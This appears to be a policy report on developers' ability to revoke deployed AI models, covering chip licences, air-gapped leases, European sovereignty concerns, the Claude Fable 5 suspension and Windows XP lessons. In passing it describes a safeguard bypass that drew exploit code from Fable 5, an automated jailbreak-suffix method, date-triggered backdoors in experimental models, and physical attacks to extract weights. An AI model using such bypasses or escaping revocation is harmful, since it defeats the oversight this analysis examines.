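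A chip that reports its location keeps running wherever it is, so the tracking requirement would not give anyone an off switch, though it could become a step towards one. If a later rule made chips stop whenever they failed to confirm their location, whoever ran the confirmation servers could disable a chip by not responding to its requests. Petrie and colleagues point out this potential for abuse and suggest that chips could hide their identity when they request confirmation.

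### Renewals across an air gap

An air gap breaks any mechanism that needs a live connection, but someone can carry renewals in by hand.

| Mechanism | On an air-gapped network | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence check in software** | Relies on a licence file delivered in advance, which the developer can't take back | Product |
| **Lease in software** | Runs out unless someone carries in a renewal | Product |
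| **Encrypted weights with key release** | Needs a key service on the isolated network, where the developer can't reach it | Product; a renewal rule is up to the developer |
| **Licence built into the chip** | Runs out unless someone carries in a renewal | Proposal for AI chips |

An isolated machine could renew its lease by courier. The machine would generate a request containing a new random number, and the courier would take it to the developer on a portable drive. The developer would then sign a licence for the courier to bring back. Petrie suggests physical delivery as a backup for when a network fails. Air-gapped sites could use it routinely, since they already receive software updates on portable drives.

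Suppose the courier comes every 30 days and the lease lasts 35, which leaves five days for a late visit. If the developer revokes permission at a random moment, the copy runs for another 20 days on average and 35 at most. That is too slow for an emergency, but the developer of Claude Gov had no way to stop an installed copy.

A classified site may refuse to let the licence request leave on a drive, since the drive could also carry secrets. The developer could avoid the need for monthly requests by delivering a year's supply of monthly licences in advance, each with its own start date. It could not then cancel the licences already delivered, so revocation could take up to a year.

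Power cuts are another problem because, in Petrie's main design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A brief failure could leave an isolated site without its model until the courier's next visit. The site's operator would therefore want to keep spare licences, and each spare would let the model run longer after a revocation.

### How these controls can fail

Confidential computing is weakest against physical attacks, which it most needs to resist on customer hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that trusted execution environments are designed to resist attacks by other software, but not by someone with physical access to the machine. Cloud companies make up for this by guarding their data centres. On a customer's own premises, the customer controls physical access and may be the attacker. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from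 what its system protects against. In October 2025, university researchers reported that an attacker with physical access could defeat the protections on current Intel and AMD servers using equipment costing under $1,000.

An ordinary business is unlikely to attack its own server to keep using a model, but a foreign intelligence service might attack one to extract the weights. It would need to succeed only once, because the extracted weights would run anywhere without a key. The risk therefore grows with the number of installations. If 1,000 sites each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 per cent. With chip licences, one successful attack does less damage, because an attacker who defeats the security blocks on one chip still has to defeat those on the next.

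Some customers will reject any arrangement that lets an outsider stop their model. Trump's June memorandum tells national-security agencies to reject such arrangements, and other buyers may insist on very long leases or ask the developer to deposit the key with a third party. One compromise is to let the hardware keep doing some approved work after a licence lapses. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights for the chip's owner, and suggest it could include running a specific model with specific safeguards. But they warn that a model's dangers may not be discovered until long after its release. If that model had been permanently approved, nobody could recall it.

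The revocation system is also a target. Petrie notes that a thief with the key that signs licences could issue unlimited licences and bypass the off switch. Someone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. A dishonest employee or a government could also misuse the system to cut off a hospital or an army for reasons unrelated to safety. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each use. The last measure would also make it harder for one party to keep renewing a licence that the others wanted to end.

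### Weights that are already public

None of these mechanisms can revoke weights that a developer has published unencrypted. A later version can require a key, but the old files will still work without one.

In principle, future chips could be designed to block a particular published model. They would have to identify it even after compression and fine-tuning, which already defeat simple searches for copies, and people could still use older chips. Requiring a licence for every large computation would avoid the need to identify the model, but it would also cover much harmless work. Some published models need little computing power (the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a laptop), and Petrie and colleagues concede that determined users will always find some unrestricted computing power and that trying to control small-scale computing is largely futile.

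Publishing a model's weights also makes any lease on its private copies pointless, because a customer whose lease has ended can download the weights and keep using the model.

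## European buyers and the fear of being cut off

Some European governments and companies want AI models that no foreign company or government can switch off. These buyers would refuse a lease, or any other lock that lets an American developer revoke their copy. The worry extends well beyond AI, since the European Union relies on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure, according to official figures cited in Birchall's *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026). Five events in 2025 and 2026 made the danger seem real, though some were less dramatic than in popular accounts.

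### Four disputed cut-offs

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court, but Microsoft said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. It did acknowledge the "disconnection" of Khan after discussions with the court, which leaves open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

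In July 2025 Microsoft cut off a whole company's email and other Microsoft services. The company, Nayara Energy, is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and the EU had sanctioned it days earlier. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that it had already paid for the services and that Microsoft had given no notice. Microsoft restored them about eight days after stopping them. The case shows how quickly an American supplier can stop a customer's work, although the sanctions that led to the cutoff came from the EU.

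Developers also turn customers away for reasons of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 per cent owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. The rule applies wherever a subsidiary operates, so it appears to cover Volvo Cars, the Swedish carmaker that China's Geely controls.

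In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. No government ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to do any of this.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fifth event was the US government's 12 June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

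Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it chose to disable both models for everyone.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, which also hosts Claude and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*, David Sacks, known as Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the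 model, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. However, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed had prompted the order.

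Anthropic's later tests support its view that the bypass was minor. Every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. In a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would help officials draw up "protocols and standards" to cover its later models.

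### Was it aimed at Europe?

European politicians from the left to the far right treated the suspension as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*, published three days later, called the suspension the "materialisation of the 'kill switch'".

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks this is a misreading. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily from all users, and gave it 90 minutes. It then turned to export controls because they were the strongest legal tool it could use immediately. No other law gave it an obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. On this account, the order singled out foreigners because export controls apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access too.

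He is probably right about the motive, but his legal analysis should worry European buyers more than he suggests. If American law gives the government a ready way to cut off foreigners and no clear way to cut off Americans, then this suspension affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. A developer that can verify nationality could obey the next order by excluding foreigners alone. The order also gives developers a reason to build such checks, since they would keep their American revenue.

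The risk seems greatest for the newest models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that an administration official said anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

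### What customers did during the suspension

Most customers had an easy substitute. Anthropic sent new sessions to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and software set to use Fable 5 stopped working until somebody changed the setting, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). But the model was three days old, so few of them can have come to depend on it. The suspension therefore shows little about what would happen if a hospital lost every American model at once.

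Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, recommended that companies design their systems so they can switch models. The National Law Review suggested that companies check which products used Fable 5 indirectly, for instance through a setting that automatically selects Anthropic's latest model. A company can take both steps without running a model itself.

Chinese developers saw an opportunity, and one said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, all came from Chinese companies. Most of that week came before the suspension, so the ranking can reflect little of any reaction to it.

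### What European buyers chose

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces concluded a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025 and announced it the following month. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several associated public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models, software and engineers. The ministry's defence AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. The ministry has not published the licence terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it may keep using an installed model after the agreement ends. Mistral would in any case have difficulty stopping a model on a military network, for the same reasons that Anthropic could not stop Claude Gov.

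In May 2025 BWI, the German armed forces' state-owned IT provider, chose Google's air-gapped cloud, which Google cannot shut off remotely, for part of the military's private cloud. The contract provides for two physically separate installations in BWI's own data centres by the end of 2027. It covers a general computing platform rather than Gemini, but Google would be equally unable to recall or shut down a model installed there. An American order could stop Google from sending updates, but BWI could keep the existing system running without them.

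Despite Microsoft's denial, the ICC also decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, Handelsblatt reported in October 2025. The open-source package comes from a company that the German government owns.

Most companies have been more relaxed. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside European and American ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that cost and performance still come first for most executives he speaks to.

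CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing, found that 46 per cent of British organisations felt pushed by geopolitical instability to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36 per cent of organisations overall. In the same research, 43 per cent said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty. The 46 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many British organisations want to run models themselves, because CUDO benefits from interest in local computing and an organisation can keep its work in Britain by using an American company's data centre there.

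Older market estimates show no matching move away from American suppliers or hosted models. The market-research firm Synergy Research estimated in July 2025 that European companies held about 15 per cent of Europe's cloud market, barely changed since 2022. Menlo Ventures, an American investor in Anthropic that gains if hosted models succeed, estimated that summer that open models handled 13 per cent of companies' AI workloads, down from 19 per cent six months earlier. Both estimates predate the Fable 5 suspension and came only about two months after the news about Khan's email, too soon to show how buyers reacted to either.

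### Prices, upgrades and switching costs

Buyers also have commercial reasons to want their own copy of a model, and these are easy to confuse with the fear of being cut off. Both are called "dependence", but they need different remedies.

A supplier can raise its prices without cutting anyone off. After the chip company Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, it stopped selling permanent licences for VMware's widely used server software and moved customers to subscriptions. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, complained that some members' costs had risen about tenfold. Customers ran the software on their own machines, but that didn't protect them from the increase. Those with an old permanent licence could refuse the subscription and keep running the version they had, without new support. A buyer worried about the price of AI should therefore check how long the licence lasts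 before asking where the model runs.

A local copy does protect against forced upgrades. A bank that has spent months testing a hosted model may have to start again when the developer retires it, as Google's customers did with Gemini 2.5. If the bank ran its own copy, it could decide when to change. A developer could offer much the same protection by promising to keep each hosted version available for several years, and could still withdraw one in an emergency.

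Lock-in is harder to remove. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and will ban switching charges from January 2027. But the law can't make a new model respond to old prompts in the same way. A company that has fine-tuned an open model and built its software around it may find it just as hard to replace as a hosted one, although the developer can't use that difficulty to charge the company more.

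A buyer with any of the three problems can still accept that the developer might recall a dangerous model. Only the fear of being cut off gives a buyer a direct reason to oppose the developer's ability to stop the model, so surveys about "sovereignty" in general will overstate how many buyers object to an off switch.

### Does keeping a switch lose the business?

Developers could use the buyers' fears as an argument for giving up control:

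1. Some buyers will not accept a model that an outsider can stop.
2. No arrangement that includes an outside switch can satisfy them.
3. A rival will sell them a suitable model without a switch.
4. Therefore, developers that keep a switch will lose these buyers' business.

Some European buyers do want AI that a foreign supplier can't shut off. The German armed forces have bought a system designed to work without any outside connection. Bull, a European maker of supercomputers, promotes its AI platform as having "no foreign off switch", so it evidently believes such customers exist. The Pentagon demanded much the same thing from American suppliers.

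The second premise follows trivially if these buyers object to every shutdown switch controlled by an outsider, but then the argument covers only armed forces, intelligence agencies and a few others. It covers the hospitals, banks and manufacturers that worried about Fable 5 only if it includes every buyer who fears being cut off, and many of those buyers would accept a switch if they could keep working after somebody used it. Several arrangements are meant to make that possible.

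| Arrangement | If a foreign government orders a cut-off | If the developer finds a dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Several hosted suppliers** | The buyer moves to a supplier the order does not reach | The developer can withdraw its model at once |
| **Supplier's promise to go to court** | The service may stop until a judge suspends the order | The developer can withdraw its model at once |
| **Escrow** | The buyer may eventually receive a copy | The developer can withdraw the model until the copy is released |
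| **Switch held by a local partner** | The partner can keep the model running | The developer must persuade the partner |
| **Switch held by the customer** | The customer can keep the model running | The developer must persuade the customer |

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection. The buyer doesn't need any supplier's permission, and a safety recall becomes easier because the developer knows that withdrawing a faulty model won't stop its customers' work. But the suppliers have to be independent of each other. A company that kept GPT-5.6 in reserve for Fable 5 would have seen Washington restrict both in the same month. Siemens' mixture of American, European and Chinese models is much safer in this respect. The buyer also has to test the reserve model regularly on its own work, which costs money even if it never needs that model.

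In April 2025 Microsoft promised to write into its contracts with European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise is useful because an unchallenged order can last indefinitely, but court challenges take time. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in March 2026, it won an injunction after 17 days, which was quick for a court. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so if Anthropic had sued over that order and won an injunction as quickly, its customers would have regained access only one day sooner.

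Microsoft also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if a court challenge failed. This resembles *escrow*, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company that releases it to the customer after an agreed event, usually the supplier's bankruptcy. An escrow for AI would have to include the weights, the software that runs them and instructions for operating both. To use them, the buyer would also need suitable servers and people who could maintain them.

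Escrow works reasonably well against bankruptcy but is dangerous as a response to government orders. Fable 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to a small group of trusted partners. If European customers had held an escrow agreement that released Fable 5's weights whenever a government suspended access, they would have received the weights of Anthropic's most capable hacking model after the June order, and they could have run it without Fable 5's filters.

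The release would probably also have broken American law. Export controls can cover a product when it moves between foreign countries, so storing a copy in Switzerland doesn't necessarily exempt it. A safer agreement would apply only to an older model and only after a long interruption, perhaps 90 days. It would give buyers little help in a short crisis like the one in June, but they could use a second supplier then.

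A switch held by a local partner suits a buyer that objects to foreign control but would accept control by someone in its own country. Google's planned Cloud Dedicated service would work roughly this way. The partner could promise to act on genuine safety warnings and ignore political ones, but it would have to tell them apart. In June, the government described a security threat, Anthropic described a misunderstanding, and many Europeans saw an American power play. A partner without access to the evidence would have had to guess, with a strong commercial reason to keep the model running.

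A customer that controls the shutdown itself has the same difficulty. Anthropic could ask it to stop a model within hours of a warning, and a contract could require it to comply. But the customer would have to give up a tool it needs because a foreign company told it to, which is close to what it wanted to avoid.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the buyer needs. Mistral still trails the leading American developers, and no other European company comes close to them in scale. For summarising reports or searching an archive, a somewhat weaker model will usually do, and a buyer can choose from many open ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do has less choice. Christakis argues that Europeans who renounced Mythos-class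 models would weaken their own defences. The bank might well accept an American off switch to get the best tool.

Google, though American, can also compete for customers that would refuse a hosted American model, because it sells air-gapped systems. This puts more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic than Mistral does on its own.

So a developer that insists on a switch will lose some contracts, mainly with armed forces and security agencies, but it can probably afford the loss. Anthropic said in 2026 that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, and presumably almost all of that revenue came from models it could withdraw. It also barred Chinese-owned companies, a decision that an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could also sell the strictest buyers an older model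 without a switch and keep its newest ones hosted. The only models it couldn't recall would then be those whose dangers it had had the most time to discover.

European procurement rules could make the pressure much stronger. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would directly affect only public-sector purchases. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, told Raconteur that foreign cloud companies could almost always keep supplying governments if they proved that their services protected European interests. A second supplier or a local partner might satisfy such a rule. If officials instead decided that no service with a foreign off switch protected European interests, developers would have to choose between keeping the switch and selling to the European public sector.

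## Windows XP after the end of support

A customer with its own copy of a model can keep running it long after the developer stops maintaining it. Owners of Microsoft's operating system Windows XP kept using it for years after support ended. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 mostly infected computers running a newer version of Windows, for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, although people often blame XP for the damage the attack did to British hospitals.

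### A deadline with exceptions

Microsoft released XP in 2001 and ended support on 8 April 2014, according to Microsoft's *Windows XP*. Computers running XP kept working but stopped receiving fixes for newly discovered flaws. About 28 per cent of PCs ran XP in the month before support ended, according to Net Applications, which estimates market shares from web traffic.

Within weeks of ending support, Microsoft made an exception and included XP in an urgent fix for its web browser. It explained in *Windows XP PCs no longer receiving updates* (2014) that support had only just ended. Large organisations could also pay for further patches. The British government bought one more year for £5.5 million, according to The Conversation's *Windows XP is still popular, so why is Microsoft pulling the plug?*

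By spring 2017 XP ran on about 7 per cent of PCs, according to TechRadar's *Will WannaCry malware finally get everyone to leave Windows XP?* StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put the share at 4.26 per cent (from Neowin's *Windows 10 market share continues to increase*). But Darrow (2017), in *Yes, Some Businesses Still Run Microsoft’s Much-Maligned Windows Vista*, cites a survey in which 52 per cent of businesses still had at least one XP machine. The share of businesses with XP matters more for security than the share of PCs running it, because an attacker may need only one weak machine to enter a network.

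### What WannaCry infected

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It spread between computers by itself, through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and built a tool to exploit it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool a month later, when anyone who had installed the update promptly was already protected against it. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May.

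Late on 12 May, Microsoft also gave the fix to every XP user, which it called a "highly unusual step" in *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). It could do this within a day because it had already prepared the fix for customers who paid for extra support.

The WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of devices. It also infected 595 family-doctor practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that the attack cancelled about 19,000 appointments. A security researcher limited the damage by finding a kill switch on the evening of the attack, which stopped WannaCry from locking newly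 infected machines but did not unlock those already locked.

Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* presents evidence against many reporters' assumption that XP was to blame. The security company Kaspersky found that 98.4 per cent of the WannaCry attacks its software had blocked were aimed at Windows 7. Its research director, Costin Raiu, knew of fewer than a dozen infected XP machines and thought most belonged to people testing the malware. The attack code did not work reliably on XP and sometimes crashed the computer.

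Kaspersky could count only attacks on its own customers. Another security company, BitSight, put Windows 7's share of infections at 67 per cent, according to Ars Technica. The two companies' figures are far apart, but Windows 7 leads in both. Most of the NHS's infected devices also ran Windows 7 without the March update, and only about 5 per cent of its computers and medical equipment still used XP.

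For most of the NHS, then, the problem was that the update had not been installed. NHS Digital, its technology agency, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Two days after the attack began, more than half of family-doctor practices had still not applied the necessary patches, probably because most were closed for the weekend.

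Publishing a corrected model may therefore not solve the problem. Microsoft had a small, free, tested fix and an automatic system for delivering it, but after two months many organisations with good reason to want it still didn't have it.

### Why organisations keep old systems

Some NHS trusts could not update their MRI scanners because the machines had XP built in and the manufacturers controlled the software. According to the National Audit Office, the manufacturers' support was often poor. A scanner can cost around a million pounds and last for ten years or more, so a hospital won't replace one just because its computer is out of date.

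Manufacturers are cautious about changing the scanner's software because a regulator approved the scanner with particular software and may want to review a change. This is sometimes an excuse, since the US Food and Drug Administration says it doesn't typically need to review changes made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity.

Other programs may also depend on the old system. If a hospital's laboratory software runs only on XP, the hospital can't replace XP without also replacing that software, retraining its staff and moving its records, even though XP seems to work. Larger trusts had more of these problems, partly because mergers had left them with many versions of Windows.

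Often nobody was clearly responsible. The hospital used the scanner, the manufacturer controlled its software, NHS Digital sent the warnings, and the Department of Health oversaw all of them without checking what they had done. The same could easily happen with a scanner that contains an AI model, and the model's developer would be another organisation that could give advice but couldn't install anything.

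### Windows 10 a year after its deadline

Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone* reports StatCounter figures that put Windows 10 on 41.7 per cent of Windows computers that month. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) gives its share a year later as 27.8 per cent, but warns that StatCounter counts web visits rather than machines.

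Businesses have moved faster. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 usage* (2026) reported that Lansweeper, which scans its customers' networks, found Windows 10 on 16.9 per cent of their Windows PCs. Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies had the highest share, 23 per cent, even though only about 1 per cent of healthcare PCs lacked the hardware for Windows 11. Old hardware therefore explains very little of healthcare's delay. More likely causes are software that depends on Windows 10, equipment certified for it, and neglect.

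Microsoft has again offered security updates past its deadline, this time for Windows 10. Businesses can buy them for up to three years, at a price that doubles each year, from $61 per computer to $122 and then $244. Home users can pay $30, or nothing if they back up their settings to a Microsoft account. In June 2026 Microsoft extended the home programme to October 2027. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026) reported the extension based on an unannounced change to Microsoft's documentation.

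The rising price of extended security updates pushes businesses to leave the old system and pays for protecting those that stay. Lansweeper expects price rises to have less effect from now on, because many of the remaining computers are attached to equipment that would cost more to replace than the updates do (ServerNews' *ESU на носу*).

Ending support altogether may move more users off old software than charging for it does. Windows 7 still had 9.6 per cent of Windows users when its last paid updates ended in January 2023, and 3.7 per cent two months later, according to TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*. These figures come from StatCounter, whose monthly numbers are erratic, so the real fall may have been smaller. A company that licenses a model privately could likewise charge more each year to support an old version and then end support. The developer of a free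 open-weight model has much less leverage, since most users never depended on its support.

### How an unchanged model becomes unsafe

An installed model stays the same until somebody replaces it, as Judge Lin found of Claude Gov, and Windows XP's code likewise did not change on the day support ended. Both can still become less safe as attackers learn more and the world around them changes.

In July 2023, nine days after Meta released Llama 2, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a new automated method for finding strings of gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a chatbot answer it. The strings worked on Llama 2 and often on hosted chatbots too. The companies behind the hosted models could block the published strings on their own servers, but Meta could not do that for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

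A harmless fault in an old model can become dangerous when its surroundings change, even if its weights stay the same. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models that write computer code and found that nearly a fifth of the software packages they recommended did not exist. A programmer who tries to install an invented package normally gets an error message. But if a criminal publishes malware under the invented name, a programmer who follows the same advice will install it.

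A model may also have had a defect from the start, like the date-triggered security flaws that researchers trained into experimental models. XP had hidden defects too, and the flaw that WannaCry exploited had probably been in Windows for many years before Microsoft fixed it.

### Why replacing a model is harder than patching Windows

Microsoft's March update changed only the file-sharing component of Windows. An AI model has no separate component for each behaviour, so its developer usually corrects a fault by training the model further, which can change answers unrelated to the fault.

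In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart by asking both to write short programs. The older version's answers ran unedited 52 per cent of the time, but the newer version's did so only 10 per cent of the time, largely because it added formatting marks around the code. A person could quickly delete the marks, but they would have broken a product that sent the answer straight to another program.

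A hospital that uses one model for ten different tasks would therefore have to test all ten before replacing it, even if the fault affected only one. It would only have to update the few servers that run the model, while a Windows patch has to reach thousands of computers. But testing is slower and needs people who understand each task. If hospitals took more than two months to install the March update, they will probably take longer to replace a model.

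Organisations that still run unsupported systems can take steps to protect themselves. NHS trusts could have kept WannaCry out with properly managed firewalls, even without the update, and could have disconnected their XP machines from the rest of the network. Similarly, a hospital can restrict who may send text to an old model, stop the model from using other software and filter the requests it receives. The filter is a weaker defence than a firewall because it has to recognise a harmful request in any wording.

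### How many people use superseded models?

Some very old models remain popular. Google published BERT, a small model used mainly to classify and search text, in 2018. In 2025 its best-known version still had tens of millions of monthly downloads from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had millions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also stayed popular after Runway withdrew it.

These figures don't show that millions of people rely on obsolete chatbots, because automatic requests inflate them and BERT is still good enough for many of its uses. Analysts could estimate XP's share because browsers send each website the name of the operating system they run on. Downloaded models send no such signal, so nobody can make an equivalent estimate for them.

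OpenAI can count the users of its hosted models, and its figures suggest that most people switch readily. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because of complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day. Free users couldn't choose it, so the share among paying users was higher.

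Even 0.1 per cent was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them were deeply attached to the model's warmth.

### Where the comparison fails

XP disappeared largely because PCs wear out. A new PC came with a newer version of Windows, so most owners eventually left XP without deciding to. Worn-out hardware won't force anyone to give up an AI model, because a company that buys a new server can copy its old model across in minutes, and the model may run faster than before. Many users will still switch to better models, probably sooner than they would switch to a new version of Windows.

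Microsoft could also write one patch that worked on almost every XP computer, because they all ran essentially the same code. Fine-tuned versions of an open model differ too much for one patch to work on almost all of them.

In one respect, open models are easier to maintain than Windows. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, so outsiders can patch it only with difficulty, though a company called 0patch has promised fixes for Windows 10 until 2030, according to Sims in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open model, so a hospital could pay another firm to correct one whose developer has lost interest or gone out of business.

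The most important difference is who benefits from the correction. Microsoft's patch protected the owner's files and took away nothing the owner wanted, so every hospital had a reason to install it. A correction to an AI model sometimes benefits its user too, for instance by stopping a medical assistant from giving the wrong dose. But it may instead protect other people from the user, as the limits on custom voices in VibeVoice-Realtime do. Better alerts, more money and clear responsibility for updates would have helped the NHS install them, but they won't persuade a fraudster to accept limits on custom voices.

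## What one developer's off switch is worth when open models are close

One objection to withdrawing a hosted model is that, if people can download a similar one, the withdrawal does little except inconvenience honest customers. A fraudster who loses access to one voice model, for example, can look for another. The strength of this objection depends on whether the harm comes from misuse or from a fault in the model itself. For misuse, it also depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

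### Marginal risk

Researchers usually discuss this problem in terms of *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to analyse it for open-weight models. They wanted people to compare an open model with closed models and older technology, such as search engines, instead of with a world that has neither. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

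1. Specify the threat, including who would use the model and for what.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much the model would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors reviewed research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of open models. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps in assessing risk.

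The same analysis applies in reverse to a model already in use. The *marginal effect* of withdrawing it is the harm that stops, minus the harm people then cause by other means. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it argued against the suspension of Claude Fable 5, since every other model it tested could write the same exploit code.

The main criticism of marginal analysis is that small additions accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their study of gpt-oss. Suppose 12 developers release models one after another, and each model raises some risk by 6 per cent over the baseline of what is already available. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the 12 releases together double the risk.

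The choice of baseline causes problems even for a single release. Zhang warns that marginal comparisons can mislead because developers often don't agree on what people could do without the model. One company might compare its model with the best open model, and another with a textbook.

Marginal analysis still seems the right way to decide what to do about one model, since a developer can't undo its competitors' releases, but it works poorly for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. A government could judge that better by measuring every model against a fixed level of danger, such as the one OpenAI's "High" threshold is meant to set.

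### Misuse and malfunction

Substitutes reduce the effect of withdrawing a model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose misuse of a hosted model causes 100 units of harm, and the developer withdraws the model. Ninety per cent of the misusers switch to an open model that is 80 per cent as effective for their purposes, and the rest give up. The switchers now cause 90 × 0.8 = 72 units of harm, so the withdrawal prevents 28 units. The misusers who gave up account for 10 of those units, and the switchers' worse tool accounts for the other 18.

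Withdrawing a model removes a share of the misuse harm equal to 1 − *s* × *e*, where *s* is the share of misusers who switch to a substitute and *e* is the substitute's effectiveness relative to the original.

| Share who switch | Effectiveness of the substitute | Harm removed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 28 |
| 99% | 95% | About 6 |
| 90% | 40% | 64 |
| 90% | 120% | −8 |

In the last row, withdrawing the model makes things worse. This could happen if the hosted model is more capable but its filters block many harmful requests, while the open model has no filters. The developer would also no longer be able to spot and ban misusers. Cutting off particular customers would then be better than withdrawing the model from everyone.

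Suppose the same model has a dangerous fault, such as sometimes deleting files it was told to keep. If 70 per cent of its copies run on the developer's servers and every copy is equally busy, a shutdown stops 70 per cent of the harm from that fault. The other 30 per cent continues on customers' machines. The number of similar models people could download makes no difference, because users don't want the fault and won't look for another model that has it.

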